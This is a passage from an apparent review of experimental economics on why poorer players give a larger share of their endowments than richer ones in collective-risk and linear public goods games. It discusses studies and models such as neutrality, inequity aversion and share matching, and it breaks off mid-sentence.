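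Milinski and his colleagues also found that the less the poor had paid by round 5, the more the rich had paid. This relationship did not appear without the deadline. They take it as a sign that the rich compensated for the poor, but it would appear in any set of groups that each raised close to €60, because if two sums add up to about the same total, one must be low when the other is high. It would also appear if the poor had paid less because the rich were paying so much. The comparison with all-rich groups is better evidence of compensation.

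Even so, the rich probably did not give a much larger share than the poor. Waichman and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that players contributed in proportion to their endowments. The deadline seems to have removed the usual contribution gap without creating a large one in the other direction.

The deadline did not clearly improve the final result either. Two thirds of the mixed groups with a deadline reached €120, compared with about 60 per cent of those without one. In a later experiment, *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, groups facing intermediate losses also reached the final target about as often as control groups.

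A deadline may change who pays because it leaves players less time to wait. Three rich players could raise the whole €60 alone by the end of round five, but only if they paid the maximum in every round from the start. *Solving the collective-risk social dilemma with risky assets* also reports a theoretical result by Abou Chakra and Traulsen that rich players contribute on behalf of poor ones only when their own property is worth protecting. In the simulations of *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, rich players contributed more when there were repeated losses during the game, even if each loss was small. When the losses were large, the rich gave more than 60 per cent of their initial wealth.

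### Unequal risk

Self-interest justifies the same maximum contribution, as a share of endowment, for rich and poor players only if they face the same risk. Suppose a player with €60 has a 50 per cent chance of losing their money and a player with €20 has a 90 per cent chance. Self-interest then justifies giving at most half of the endowment for the rich player and at most nine tenths for the poor player. Unequal risk can therefore give the poor a selfish reason to contribute a larger share of their endowments.

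Burton-Chellew, May and West tested this combination in 2013. They compared equal groups with three kinds of unequal group, in which rich and poor players faced the same risk, the rich faced a higher risk, or the poor did. According to Waichman and colleagues, 87 per cent of equal groups reached the target, compared with 62 per cent when only wealth was unequal. Brown and Kroll describe this effect as not significant. Clearly distinguishing a 25-point gap between two such rates from chance would take more than about 20 groups of each kind.

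Groups succeeded much less often when the poor faced the higher risk than when the rich did. Burton-Chellew and his colleagues attribute this to the rich, who contributed a smaller share of their money when they were less at risk.

In the version by Waichman and colleagues where poorer players also stood to lose more, however, richer players carried more of the burden than their lower risk would suggest. Self-interest would justify each player giving at most €19.20, or €115.20 per group, so a group could reach €120 only if someone gave more than that limit. In successful groups, richer and poorer players gave equal shares of their endowments. This came to about €24 for each richer player, nearly €5 over the limit, and about €16 for each poorer player, well within it.

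It may matter that Burton-Chellew and his colleagues varied the probability of loss, while Waichman and colleagues gave everyone the same two-in-three probability and varied how much they would lose.

In some experiments with equal endowments, unequal risk has had little effect on contributions. In the 2025 experiment by Malthouse and colleagues, the limits were £5 for the safer players and £9 for the more exposed ones. The safer players gave £5.18 on average and the more exposed players £5.54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Splitting the £24 target equally would have required £6 from each player, £1 more than the safer players' limit.

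Malthouse and colleagues also cite an experiment by Reindl (2022), in which some players stood to lose more than others. The players with more to lose gave more, but equal and unequal groups succeeded equally often.

Players can also make risk unequal themselves. In the 34-country experiment, anyone who bought private protection no longer needed the group to succeed, and the rich bought it more often. The University of Warwick's *International study highlights the costs of allowing the wealthy to opt out* describes the result as inefficient and more unequal, with vulnerable communities left unprotected. This fits Burton-Chellew and his colleagues' finding that rich players contribute less when they face less risk.

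### A risk that falls with each payment

In the games so far, a group that raises €119 of €120 faces the same risk as one that raises nothing. Brown and Kroll changed this in some of their groups. The chance of loss began at 100 per cent and fell steadily as the fund grew, reaching zero at $120. In other groups, players were certain to lose their money if they missed the target, but the target was a hidden number between $0 and $120, with every value equally likely. The two versions offer the same expected earnings, because a group that raises $60 has a 50 per cent chance of loss in both. If *C* is the total in the fund, a player expects

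(*C* ÷ 120) × (*e* − *c*).

Paying another dollar makes the player more likely to keep what they have left, but leaves them with a dollar less to keep. A selfish player gains from paying as long as they have more money left than there is in the fund.

With equal endowments of $40, this leads each player to give about $5.70. With three players on $50 and three on $30, it leads the rich to give $12.50 each and the poor to give nothing. The fund then holds $37.50, and each rich player has $37.50 left. The poor have only $30, so they have no selfish reason to contribute. The contribution gap is minus 25 percentage points. But with a known target and a fixed 50 per cent risk, the same endowments lead selfish players to give either nothing or half each.

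A gradual risk should therefore move the burden to the rich. Brown and Kroll's main results do not show whether it did, because they compare group totals, not what rich and poor players each gave. Those totals were far above the selfish prediction of about $37, so self-interest poorly predicts how players behaved in this game.

The experiment involved 378 students at Colorado State University, in 63 groups. Each group played the ten-round game three times, and the researchers paid players for one of the three, chosen at random.

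| Version | Equal groups reaching $120 | Unequal groups reaching $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Known target, fixed 50% risk | 18 of 30 games | 21 of 30 games |
| Known target, risk falls with payments | 9 of 36 games | 18 of 33 games |
| Hidden target | 0 of 30 games | 0 of 30 games |

Unequal groups did better than equal groups when the risk fell gradually (p = 0.002). The rich had the most to gain from each payment, but this does not seem to explain the result, because they had the same incentive when the target was hidden, and inequality made no difference there. Brown and Kroll could not explain the result and suspect it is an anomaly. The 69 games in that comparison also came from only 23 groups.

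Hiding the target lowered contributions whether or not players were equal. Groups gave less than $100 on average, compared with $110 or more when they knew the target. Brown and Kroll suggest that a known target gives players a clear goal even when they could do better for themselves by paying less.

### Separating the causes

The rich gave relatively more when they had a reason to catch up with the poor, as in Magdeburg, or when early losses threatened everyone. They gave relatively less when the poor faced most of the risk, at least in the experiment by Burton-Chellew and his colleagues. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

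The evidence for the deadline's effect is the most direct, because mixed groups with and without it played otherwise similar games. But there were only 12 groups of each kind, and the test that showed the rich giving more compared 12 mixed groups with eight all-rich groups.

In Magdeburg, every unequal group went through the forced rounds, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if players had simply received €40 or €28. The contrast with Barcelona suggests that past payments matter, but the Barcelona players also faced a higher risk, had a wider range of endowments and came from the general public.

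It is also unclear whether pledges led the rich to pay more. Tavoni and colleagues report the average contributions of all eight successful unequal groups together, and six of these had made pledges. The two groups that succeeded without pledges are too few to show how rich and poor players usually divide the cost when they cannot communicate.

A larger experiment could test whether past payments affect how much players give. Some groups would go through the forced rounds, as in the Magdeburg experiment. Others would start with €40 or €28 each and find €36 already in the fund, paid in by the researchers. Both kinds of group would face the same incentives, so if the rich gave a larger share only after the forced rounds, the difference would have to come from how players thought about the earlier payments. Comparing success rates as well would take many more groups than the Magdeburg experiment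 had. If the true rates were 50 and 20 per cent, the researchers would need about 40 groups of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

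## The same gap in other public goods games

Few collective-risk experiments have compared rich and poor players, and their rules differ in many ways. Linear public goods games are far more common, and they have no target or risk of loss. If poorer players also give a larger share in these games, the target and the risk cannot be the only causes.

### Rich and poor players in a linear game

In *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, Buckley and Croson (2006) reported what they believed was the first comparison of rich and poor players in a linear game. They used nine groups of four. In each group, two players received 25 tokens every round and the other two received 50. Players could keep a token, which was worth one cent, or put it into a group account that paid half a cent to each of the four members. The groups stayed together for ten rounds.

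Selfish players would give nothing, but Buckley and Croson considered two kinds of unselfish player. If people care about others' earnings as well as their own, richer players should give more tokens than poorer ones. If people dislike unequal earnings, richer players should give both more tokens and a larger share of their endowment. Because the group account pays everyone the same, earnings differ only by the number of tokens players keep. To earn the same in a round, a player with 50 tokens would have to give 25 more than a player with 25.

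Poorer players gave a larger share of their tokens than richer players, by 11 percentage points, but Buckley and Croson found no significant difference in the number of tokens the two types gave.

Their published estimate is that poorer players gave 1.6 tokens more per round than richer players, but the sign is probably wrong. In the same table, the starting level of contributions is 15.2 tokens when the calculation leaves out income, and 16.0 for richer players when it includes income. Half of the players were rich, so by these figures richer players gave 0.8 tokens more than the average and poorer players 0.8 less. Combined with the 11-point gap in shares, this 1.6-token difference implies that richer players gave about 9 tokens per round, or 17 per cent of their endowments, and poorer players about 7, or 28 per cent.

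On this reading, the rich gave slightly more money but a much smaller share of their endowments, with an elasticity of about 0.3. But the experiment had only 36 players, so the true difference in the amount given could be anywhere from zero to at least three or four tokens.

Buckley and Croson suggest that players felt they should give a fair share whatever their income, perhaps a quarter of the total in a group of four. As evidence, they show that players who had given less than the group average tended to give more in the next round, by about 0.56 tokens for every token they were below it.

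This is weak evidence for a fair-share rule. If players picked contributions at random around the same average, those who gave little in one round would usually give more in the next, and the same calculation would produce a figure of 1. Players also learned the group's average contribution in tokens after each round, which may have encouraged them to compare amounts rather than shares.

The experiment had only six groups with equal endowments, three with 25 tokens each and three with 50. That is too few to show whether the gap arises because the rich give less than people in equal groups or because the poor give more.

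### Data from 24 experiments

Suchon and Théroude (2025) could make that comparison in *Cooperation across the inequality divide*. They looked for published linear games with unequal endowments, found 30 that met their criteria and obtained the original data for 24. The data cover 7,650 participants in groups of three to five. Buckley and Croson's experiment is not among the 24, so it is separate evidence.

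Suchon and Théroude call players rich if their endowment is above their group's median and poor otherwise. Poor players gave 55.3 per cent of their endowments on average and rich players 43.2 per cent, a gap of 12 percentage points. Players in groups with equal endowments gave about 58 per cent.

The small difference between the poor and the members of equal groups could easily be due to chance. After allowing for differences between the experiments, such as group size and the return on contributions, Suchon and Théroude estimate that the rich gave about 11 points less than members of equal groups, while the poor gave almost exactly the same.

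They also estimated how the gap changes with the Gini coefficient of the endowments.

| Gini coefficient | Predicted share, poor | Predicted share, rich | Contribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 56.2% | 52.6% | 3.5 points |
| 0.125 | 55.2% | 49.0% | 6.2 points |
| 0.25 | 53.1% | 41.0% | 12.1 points |
| 0.448 | 50.5% | 30.7% | 19.8 points |

As inequality rises, the share the rich give falls steeply. The share the poor give falls slightly, but this decline could be due to chance.

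The gap can widen with inequality even if players respond to their endowments in the same way. In a group that is half rich and half poor, a rich player has about 1.3, 1.7 and 3 times as much as a poor one at the first three Gini coefficients in the table. The predicted shares then give elasticities of 0.74, 0.77 and 0.76, so a player with 10 per cent more money gives roughly 7.5 per cent more at each of these levels. The gap grows because the endowments are further apart. In Barcelona and Warwick, the elasticity was about 0.6.

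The figure of almost 20 points is less certain than the others. Only two of the 24 experiments had an average Gini coefficient above 0.26, and one of those, by Hauser and colleagues (2021), had 900 of the participants, so the estimate for very unequal groups depends heavily on it. Researchers usually assigned wealth at random within an experiment, but they chose how unequal its groups would be, so very unequal experiments may differ from the others in ways the calculation does not account for.

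### The first round and later rounds

In the first round, the gap was no wider in very unequal groups than in mildly unequal ones. Suchon and Théroude estimate that a higher Gini coefficient had almost the same effect on rich and poor players in that round (p = 0.932 for the difference). The test covers only how the gap changes with inequality, so rich players may still have given a smaller share than poor players from the start.

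The gap seems to have widened with inequality as players reacted to each other. If the rich had a fixed idea of how much to give from a large endowment, the gap should have widened with inequality in the first round, before players had seen what anyone else gave. However, a few of the experiments lasted only one round, so the first-round data come from a slightly different set of experiments than the later data.

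The gap also widened with inequality, but more slowly, in games with punishment, where players can pay to reduce the earnings of someone who gives too little. Raising the Gini coefficient by 0.1 added about 4.4 points to the gap without punishment and 1.6 points with it. The second figure comes from only six experiments and could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Earned endowments made a similar difference. The same increase in inequality added about 4 points to the gap when endowments did not depend on what players had done earlier in the experiment, and about 2 points when they did. Suchon and Théroude had only six experiments with earned endowments and did not test whether the two rates differed. Malthouse and colleagues found no effect of earned wealth on contributions in their collective-risk games, but they compared groups with the same level of inequality.

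### Giving less or giving more than equals

In linear games, then, the gap comes almost entirely from the rich.

In Barcelona, by contrast, members of equal groups gave 54 per cent. The richest players in unequal groups gave only 7 percentage points less, while the poorest gave 17 points more.

Part of the contrast comes from comparing the poorest players with the richest. Suchon and Théroude's division would class the Barcelona players with €50 and €60 as rich and everyone else as poor. On that division, the poor gave an average of 61 per cent of their endowments and the rich 50 per cent. This gap of about 11 points is only a little wider than the 8 or 9 points we would expect from the linear games at a Gini coefficient of 0.18. But the poor still gave about 7 points more than members of equal groups, which the poor in the linear games did not do.

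The target is a likely reason poorer players give a larger share in collective-risk games. In a linear game, when the rich hold back, the group raises less and everybody earns a little less. In a collective-risk game, the group may miss the target and lose nearly everything unless someone makes up the difference. The unequal Barcelona groups all reached the target and raised about the same share of their money as the equal groups, so if the rich gave a smaller share, the poor had to give a larger one.

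In the failing groups in Warwick, rich and poor players gave almost the same low share, which fits this account. But Warwick had no groups with equal endowments, so nobody knows what share their players would have given under those rules.

To explain the gap, researchers therefore need to answer two separate questions: why rich players give a smaller share than players with equal endowments, which they do even without a target, and why poor players make up the difference when there is a target.

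### When richer players have less to gain

Published linear and threshold games are hard to compare because they differ in so many other details. In their 2026 experiments, Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of game with students at the same university in Beijing. More than 1,600 people took part, about 1,100 of them in pairs and the rest in groups of four.

In an unequal pair, one player received 36 points every round and the other 12. The experimenters also varied productivity, the number by which they multiplied each player's contribution. In the linear game, either both players had a productivity of 1.6, or one had 1.9 and the other 1.3. Each pair played at least 20 rounds. Everyone then switched roles and played again with a new partner, so the same people were rich in one half of the experiment and poor in the other.

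The richer player gave more points but a smaller share in all three kinds of unequal linear game. Wang and colleagues found the smallest gap when the richer player was also the more productive one.

The players' incentives may explain this gap. The two players split the proceeds evenly, so if both give everything, they earn the same amount whatever they started with. A player who began with 36 points has much less to gain from this than a player who began with 12. The table compares each player's earnings when both give everything and when both give nothing.

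| Productivity | Richer player's gain | Poorer player's gain | Rounds in which both gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player higher | 6.0 | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Equal | 2.4 | 26.4 | 26.1% |
| Richer player lower | −1.2 | 22.8 | 18.3% |

Pairs achieved full cooperation more often when the richer player stood to gain more from it. But even when full cooperation left the richer player slightly worse off than if nobody had given anything, both players gave everything in almost a fifth of rounds.

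The same reasoning doesn't work for a collective-risk game such as the one in Barcelona, where the rich gained the most from success. If rich players give a smaller share in both games, low gains from cooperation can explain it in the other game but not in the collective-risk game.

The contribution gap made the Barcelona players more unequal, but in the linear games that Wang and colleagues ran, inequality fell in each kind of unequal game. The proceeds of those games are split evenly, so the poorer player gets a large return on the richer player's contribution, which more than makes up for the gap in the shares they contribute.

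### Threshold games with a fixed reward

In the threshold games, Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that a pair would reach it if both players gave half of their endowments. Success always earned each player 20 points. When productivity differed, one player's contributions counted three times as much as the other's.

In every version, the most common outcome was for each player to give half. But when endowments were unequal, the richer player again gave more points but a smaller share on average, unless the richer player was also the more productive one.

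When the richer player was more productive, that player gave more on both measures. The pair then needed 60 units, and each point from the richer player counted as three. If each gave half of their endowment, the richer player would contribute 18 points and the poorer player 6. But the richer player could also reach the threshold alone by contributing 20, so the poorer player's 6 points would save the richer player only 2.

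Wang and colleagues report that in many of these pairs only the richer player contributed. Such a pair saves 4 points overall, but the richer player gains nothing, because the reward of 20 only covers the cost. These pairs pulled the average contribution gap below zero.

In "best-shot" games, only the largest single contribution counts, so it makes sense for one person to do all the giving. Suchon and Théroude cite a best-shot experiment by Kroll, Cherry and Shogren (2007) in which the rich contributed a larger share than the poor.

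The gap is also less regular in threshold games. Suchon and Théroude list several experiments in which rich and poor players gave about the same share, including one by Rapoport and Suleiman (1993) and three of the four versions of a game by Brekke, Konow and Nyborg (2017). Suchon and Théroude suggest that a target helps players settle on proportional contributions. Players do settle on them in some games, but they clearly did not in the Barcelona or Warwick experiments.

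Pairs with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often than equal pairs, whichever player was more productive. Most of their difficulty came in the early rounds, when many pairs gave too much or too little. Unequal groups of four continued to do badly throughout the game. Players in all these groups also differed in productivity, so the experiment does not show how much of the poor performance came from unequal endowments alone.

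Three of the five versions for pairs reuse data from an earlier experiment, apparently the one that Wang and colleagues published in 2023, so the two papers are not entirely independent. The earlier paper has more detail on why groups failed. Taking half from each player as the standard, Wang and colleagues found that most failures in unequal pairs occurred because the richer player or both players gave too little. Only a small minority of failures occurred because the poorer player alone gave too little.

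In about a quarter of the unequal pairs in that experiment, both players kept giving half of their endowments. Other pairs gave equal amounts, settled somewhere between the two rules or gave nothing. But when the researchers asked afterwards which division was fairest, the most common answer was clearly that both players should give the same share of their endowments. As in Barcelona, many people thought proportional giving was fair but didn't give that way themselves.

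Making the richer player three times as rich as the poorer one, instead of twice, hardly changed how often pairs succeeded. Differences in productivity also did little harm when endowments were equal, and such pairs reached the threshold about 90 per cent of the time. The two players usually gave the same amount, although together they would have spent less if only the more productive one had given.

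### Whether inequality lowers total giving

Suchon and Théroude found that unequal groups in linear games gave 45.6 per cent of their money on average, compared with 58.6 per cent in equal groups. A Gini coefficient of 0.25 lowers the total contribution by about 10 percentage points after controlling for other differences between the experiments.

Some of this follows from the contribution gap. In a group that is half rich and half poor, with a Gini coefficient of 0.25, the rich hold three quarters of the money. When they give a smaller share of their money, the total falls much more than it would if the poor did the same.

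Suchon and Théroude mention three experiments in which inequality had no effect on contributions or even raised them. Two took place in South Africa, and Suchon and Théroude suggest that people there may have reacted differently because they live in one of the world's most unequal countries. Pooling the data averages out such differences, so inequality may still be harmless in some places or under some rules.

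In Wang and colleagues' linear games, pairs with unequal endowments gave less than equal pairs if both players were equally productive. If the richer player was more productive, the pair gave about 70 per cent of its points, as much as an equal pair. It also earned more than any other kind of pair, because the player whose contributions were multiplied the most held most of the points.

Other experiments use non-linear games, in which each extra contribution brings a smaller return than the last. Even selfish players give something, because the first contributions are worth more to them than they cost. In these games, inequality often leaves total giving unchanged or increases it, as economists had predicted.

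### The neutrality prediction

In 1983 the economist Peter Warr showed that taking money from one contributor to a public good and giving it to another should not change the total they provide. Economists call this result neutrality. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, proved it under more general conditions and worked out what happens when the transfer is large.

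Suppose two people have €60 each, and each can spend money privately or give it to a shared public good. Each judges the outcome by multiplying their own private spending by the total given to the public good. Whatever the other person gives, these two amounts have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal. If each gives €20, the public good receives €40 and each person has €40 left to spend, so neither wants to change.

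Now suppose €10 moves from one person to the other, so that they have €70 and €50. If the richer person gives €10 more than before and the poorer person €10 less, their contributions are €30 and €10. The transfer changes how much each person gives, but the public good still receives €40, each person still has €40 left, and again neither wants to change their contribution.

This stops working if the transfer is larger than the poorer person's original contribution. If the two people have €90 and €30, the poorer person would have to give minus €10 to restore the old position. This is impossible, so they give nothing. The richer person gives €45, and the public good grows from €40 to €45.

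According to *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), the neutrality result holds only if money moves solely between contributors and all of them still contribute afterwards. Selfish players in a linear public goods game give nothing, so the result doesn't apply to them. The fall in giving that Suchon and Théroude observed in linear games therefore doesn't contradict it. A collective-risk game has many equilibria, and the theory doesn't predict which one players will choose after a transfer.

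The theory also predicts that the richer person gives a larger share, contrary to the usual finding. When two selfish people have €70 and €50, the richer one is predicted to give 43 per cent and the poorer one 20 per cent, a contribution gap of minus 23 percentage points. They end up with equal amounts to spend, as the equal-payoff rule would require.

Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger (2013) tested the prediction with groups of four in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*. According to an earlier version of the paper, the groups played ten rounds, then played again after the experimenters redistributed the money within each group. Some groups went from equal to unequal endowments and others from unequal to equal, while two sets of control groups kept their original endowments.

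As the theory predicts, redistribution did not change how much the groups gave in total. But individuals changed their contributions by less than the theory predicts, and poor players exceeded the amount predicted for selfish players by significantly more than rich players did.

Larger differences in endowments have increased total giving in some experiments. In *Heterogeneity and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1999), Chan, Mestelman and colleagues used groups of three that could not communicate to test the prediction that inequality would make no difference. According to Buckley and Croson, unequal groups in that experiment gave more than equal ones.

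Rouaix, Figuières and Willinger, in *The trade-off between welfare and equality in a public good experiment* (2015), found that players were better off overall when the experimenters replaced equal endowments with unequal ones. The example above suggests how this can happen. When the endowments change from €60 each to €90 and €30, the richer person's score rises from 1,600 to 2,025 and the poorer person's falls from 1,600 to 1,350, so the total rises from 3,200 to 3,375.

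Maurice and colleagues' results also show why a stable total is poor evidence that people behave as the theory describes. Suppose that after the €10 transfer, the richer person in the example gives only €2 more and the poorer person only €2 less. The public good still receives €40, but the richer person now gives 31 per cent of their money and the poorer person 36 per cent. If people start from equal contributions and adjust them by less than a third of what they gain or lose, the total stays the same and the poorer person gives the larger share.

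## Models of why the share falls as the endowment rises

The best-known models of unselfish behaviour and the theory of selfish private giving both predict that richer players give a larger share of their endowment. Most experiments contradict this prediction. Models in which people care about what others contribute, rather than what others earn, fit the experiments better, but each leaves something unexplained.

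### Disliking unequal earnings

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), tried to explain why people are generous in some experiments and selfish in others. Of the 1,042 participants in the linear public goods games they reviewed, 73 per cent gave nothing in the final round. In a similar game where players could pay to punish each other, about 80 per cent gave everything.

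They suggested that some people are selfish and others dislike unequal earnings. A player who earns *x* has a utility, or overall satisfaction, of

*x* − *a* × (how far others are ahead, on average) − *b* × (how far others are behind, on average).

The weight *a* measures envy and *b* measures guilt. Both averages cover all the other players, but the envy average counts zero for anyone who is not ahead, and the guilt average counts zero for anyone who is not behind. Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt and that *b* is below 1, because someone with a *b* of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce their lead by a dollar.

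They applied this to public goods games with equal endowments. Buckley and Croson worked out what a simplified version implies for their own game, with endowments of 50 and 25 tokens. If a poor player gives 5 tokens, a rich player who wants equal earnings has to give 30, so that both keep 20. That is 20 per cent of the poor player's endowment and 60 per cent of the rich player's. The rich player's share is always larger, unless both give everything.

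In the full model, poor players give nothing while they are behind. Each token given in that game returns half a token to every member, so the giver loses half a token and drops by a whole token relative to each of the other three. Giving makes a player who is ahead of all three feel less guilty, and that player gives if *b* is above 0.5. For a player who is behind even one person, the relief from guilt minus the extra envy is worth less than a third of a token, too little to make up for the half token lost.

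The poor players in the experiment nevertheless gave over a quarter of their tokens, while the rich kept most of theirs. Some of the poor players may have given early on to encourage the others. Buckley and Croson also checked whether players were comparing their total earnings so far, rather than their endowments. Players with below-average earnings still gave a share 16 percentage points larger than the rest did. A related model by Bolton and Ockenfels (2000), in which people care about their own earnings and their relative standing, fails in the same way.

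Altruism doesn't explain why poorer players give a larger share either. In Buckley and Croson's version, people value their own earnings and the average earnings of the others, and an extra token matters less the more someone already has. They derive only that the rich should give more tokens, but the model also implies equal earnings if everyone has the same preferences and gives something. If one player earned more than another, the higher earner would value their own last token less, and the others' tokens more, than the lower earner would, so the two could not both be satisfied with what they were giving. Equal earnings again require the rich to give a larger share of their endowment.

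A dislike of unequal earnings also fits the Barcelona results badly. The poorest players kept €5.90 on average, about €14.70 less than the other members of their groups, so success was worth 5.90 − 14.70*a* to a poorest player with an envy weight of *a*. If nobody had contributed and the whole group had faced a single draw, that player would have had a one-in-ten chance of keeping €20 while the others kept an average of €24 more, which is worth 2 − 2.40*a*. Success is better for the player only if *a* is below about 0.32.

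Fehr and Schmidt assume that 70 per cent of people have an *a* of at least 0.5, a figure they chose to match bargaining experiments. If that were right, most of the poorest players would have preferred to let their group fail, but every group succeeded.

The model fits the Magdeburg results much better, since rich and poor players in successful groups finished with about €20 each. But everyone had started with €40, so players who wanted equal shares of the original money would also have finished with about €20 each.

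The model could still be right about envy and guilt but wrong about what people compare. Fehr and Schmidt treat equal earnings as the natural standard because participants enter the laboratory as equals, but they accept that evidence should decide which standard is right. Players who have just received €20 or €60 may treat those sums as the starting point and judge each other by how much they give up.

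### Matching the share that others give

Suchon and Théroude built a model on this idea to explain their results from linear games. Their players want money, but they also feel uncomfortable if the share they give differs from the average share they expect from others. A player's utility is

(money earned) − γ × (*s* − *ŝ*)².

Here *s* is the share of the endowment that the player gives, *ŝ* is the average share the player expects the others to give, and γ measures how strongly the player wants to match that average. Squaring the difference makes a large departure from the average much more uncomfortable than a small one.

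Let *e* be the player's endowment and α the amount that each contributed unit returns to every member, including the giver. Giving one more unit then costs the player 1 − α. Raising the share by a small step therefore costs (1 − α) × *e* times the size of that step. If the player is below the expected average, the same step reduces the discomfort by 2γ × (*ŝ* − *s*) times its size. The best share is the one at which these two effects are equal:

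*s*\* = *ŝ* − (1 − α) × *e* ÷ (2γ).

Suppose that α is 0.4, γ is 60 and everyone expects the others to give 60 per cent. A player with 10 units gives 0.6 − (0.6 × 10 ÷ 120), or 55 per cent. A player with 30 units gives 0.6 − (0.6 × 30 ÷ 120), or 45 per cent. The rich player gives more units, 13.5 compared with 5.5, but a smaller share.

Both players equally dislike giving a share 5 percentage points below the average. But raising the share by 5 points takes half a unit from the poor player and one and a half units from the rich one, so the rich player stops at a lower share.

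This explains the gap, but not why the poor in linear games give about the same share as members of equal groups. If all players had 20 units and expected 60 per cent, they would give 50 per cent, less than the poor player's 55. Suchon and Théroude suggest that inequality also makes people more pessimistic about each other. The table shows what happens if the expected share falls to 55 per cent.

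| Group | Expected share | Player with 10 | Player with 20 | Player with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60% | – | 50% | – |
| Unequal, same expectations | 60% | 55% | – | 45% |
| Unequal, lower expectations | 55% | 50% | – | 40% |

In the last row, the poor give the same as members of the equal group and the rich give 10 points less, which is close to the pattern in the 24 experiments. As inequality increases, the poor have less to lose by giving a particular share, but they also expect less from others, and the two effects roughly cancel. For the rich, both effects reduce giving.

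Suchon and Théroude inferred the fall in expectations from the contributions and did not measure it, though they cite earlier experiments in which differences between players led to pessimism. In one of these, *Inequality, institutions and cooperation*, Markussen, Sharma and colleagues ran a public goods game with over 1,300 people across rural Vietnam. Inequality reduced total giving because people with high endowments gave a smaller share. It did more harm in places with more corruption, where people were also more pessimistic. This links pessimism to corruption but does not show that inequality causes pessimism.

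The Vietnamese game had only one round, so the rich gave a smaller share without seeing what anyone else did. The matching model can explain this, because players have expectations about what others will give before they start.

It has more trouble with how the gap changes. If rich and poor have the same expectations, the gap between their shares is

(1 − α) × (rich endowment − poor endowment) ÷ (2γ).

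The formula no longer includes expectations, so the gap should be wider in more unequal groups from the first round, however pessimistic people are. In the pooled data, it widened with inequality only in later rounds. The model could fit this result if rich and poor players developed different expectations as they played, but Suchon and Théroude do not include that possibility.

Experience should also correct the players' expectations. In the example, rich and poor players expect 60 per cent from the others but give 50 per cent on average. If they then expected 50 per cent in the next round, they would give an average of 40 per cent, and contributions would fall by 10 points a round. Suchon and Théroude estimate that the share a group gives in real games falls by only about 1 point a round. This slow decline is consistent with a gap of about 10 points only if players move their expectations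 a tenth of the way towards what they have just seen.

The extra money is also unlikely to matter so much to the rich. The average endowment in the pooled experiments was worth about $6 at 1998 prices. If half of a group had $9 each and the other half $3, the usual gap of 12 points would mean each extra dollar lowered the share by 2 points. But when Suchon and Théroude compared groups playing for different stakes, an extra dollar lowered the share by only about 0.1 points. High-stakes experiments may differ in other ways, and a few very large endowments could distort the estimate. Even so, people seem to respond much more to how rich they are within their group than to the amount of money at stake.

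Not every experiment has shown a gap. In *Income Inequality, Reciprocity and Public Good Provision*, Hofmeyr, Burns and Visser (2007) found that secondary school students with high and low endowments gave the same fraction. The matching model allows this if γ is large, because players then stay close to the expected share whatever it costs them. But the experiment had only 80 participants and fairly mild inequality. The pooled data suggest a gap of about 6 points at that level of inequality, which a sample this small could easily miss.

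### Caring about amounts as well as shares

In the matching model, players compare only shares. In their 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues allow two players to care about equal amounts too. If the players have endowments *e*₁ and *e*₂ and contribute *c*₁ and *c*₂, each has a utility of

payoff − *A* × |*c*₁ − *c*₂| ÷ (larger endowment) − *S* × |*c*₁ ÷ *e*₁ − *c*₂ ÷ *e*₂|.

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts, not its direction. *A* is the weight on equal amounts and *S* the weight on equal shares. If both are zero, players care only about money.

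In the threshold game where one player has 36 points and the other has 12, they must give 24 between them. If both give half their points, their shares are equal but their amounts differ by 12 points, a third of the larger endowment, so each player loses *A* ÷ 3. If both give 12 points, their amounts are equal but one gives a third of their endowment and the other gives everything. Their shares then differ by two thirds, so each player loses 2*S* ÷ 3.

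Wang and colleagues simulated players who revise their rules for contributing instead of working out the best choice. Each rule fixes a player's first contribution and their response to every possible contribution by the partner in the previous round, so players can reciprocate. After a pair has played 20 rounds, the computer picks one player and a random alternative rule, and calculates the utility that rule would have brought against the same partner. The higher that utility, the more likely the player is to switch. In the version that fitted best, a player adopts a rule worth one unit more about 73 per cent of the time, and an equally good rule half of the time.

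The researchers repeated this ten million times for each combination of weights and looked for the combination that best reproduced the pairs' total gains in the experiment.

| Games | Weight on equal amounts (*A*) | Weight on equal shares (*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 14 |
| Threshold | 18 | 94 |
| Both together | 4 | 20 |

In linear games, the gap can arise even if players don't care about giving equal amounts. When both players are equally productive, the giver loses 0.2 points for each point contributed. If the rich player is giving a smaller share than the partner, one more point brings the shares closer by 1/36, which is worth 14 ÷ 36, or about 0.39 points. For a poor player in the same position, one more point is worth 14 ÷ 12, or about 1.17 points. The poor player therefore has a much stronger reason to catch up, much as in the matching model. When the rich player is the more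 productive one, that player loses only 0.05 points for each point contributed, and so has a stronger reason to catch up than when both are equally productive. The experiment found the smallest gap in this case.

The weights for the threshold games are less certain. Wang and colleagues report that many combinations fit about equally well, though all give some weight to both amounts and shares. The fit used only the average gain in five versions of the game, which provides little information for choosing two weights and the rate of switching. Although the researchers did not fit the model to contributions, the simulations reproduced many of them. The simulations did not reproduce the larger share that rich players gave when they were more productive.

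The weight on equal shares is almost seven times as large in the threshold games as in the other game. If the weights described lasting preferences, they should be similar in both, since the players were students at the same university. A single pair of weights for both games fits less well and overestimates how often unequal pairs reach the threshold. The threshold weights are also implausible as a description of each player. With an *S* of 94, giving equal amounts would lower each player's utility by about 63 units, three times the reward for success, yet some real pairs did give equal amounts.

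### How two rules produce a compromise

Under this utility function, even for people who care about both rules, a split between equal shares and equal amounts is never better than the better of the two. Moving from equal shares towards equal amounts reduces one penalty and increases the other, each at a constant rate, so the total also changes at a constant rate. With the threshold weights, the total penalty is 6 at equal shares, about 34 halfway, and about 63 at equal amounts.

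Averages can still fall in between if some people follow one rule and some the other, or if players try out different rules as they learn. Individuals will also compromise if their discomfort grows with the square of the distance from each rule, as it does in the matching model. A player then gives

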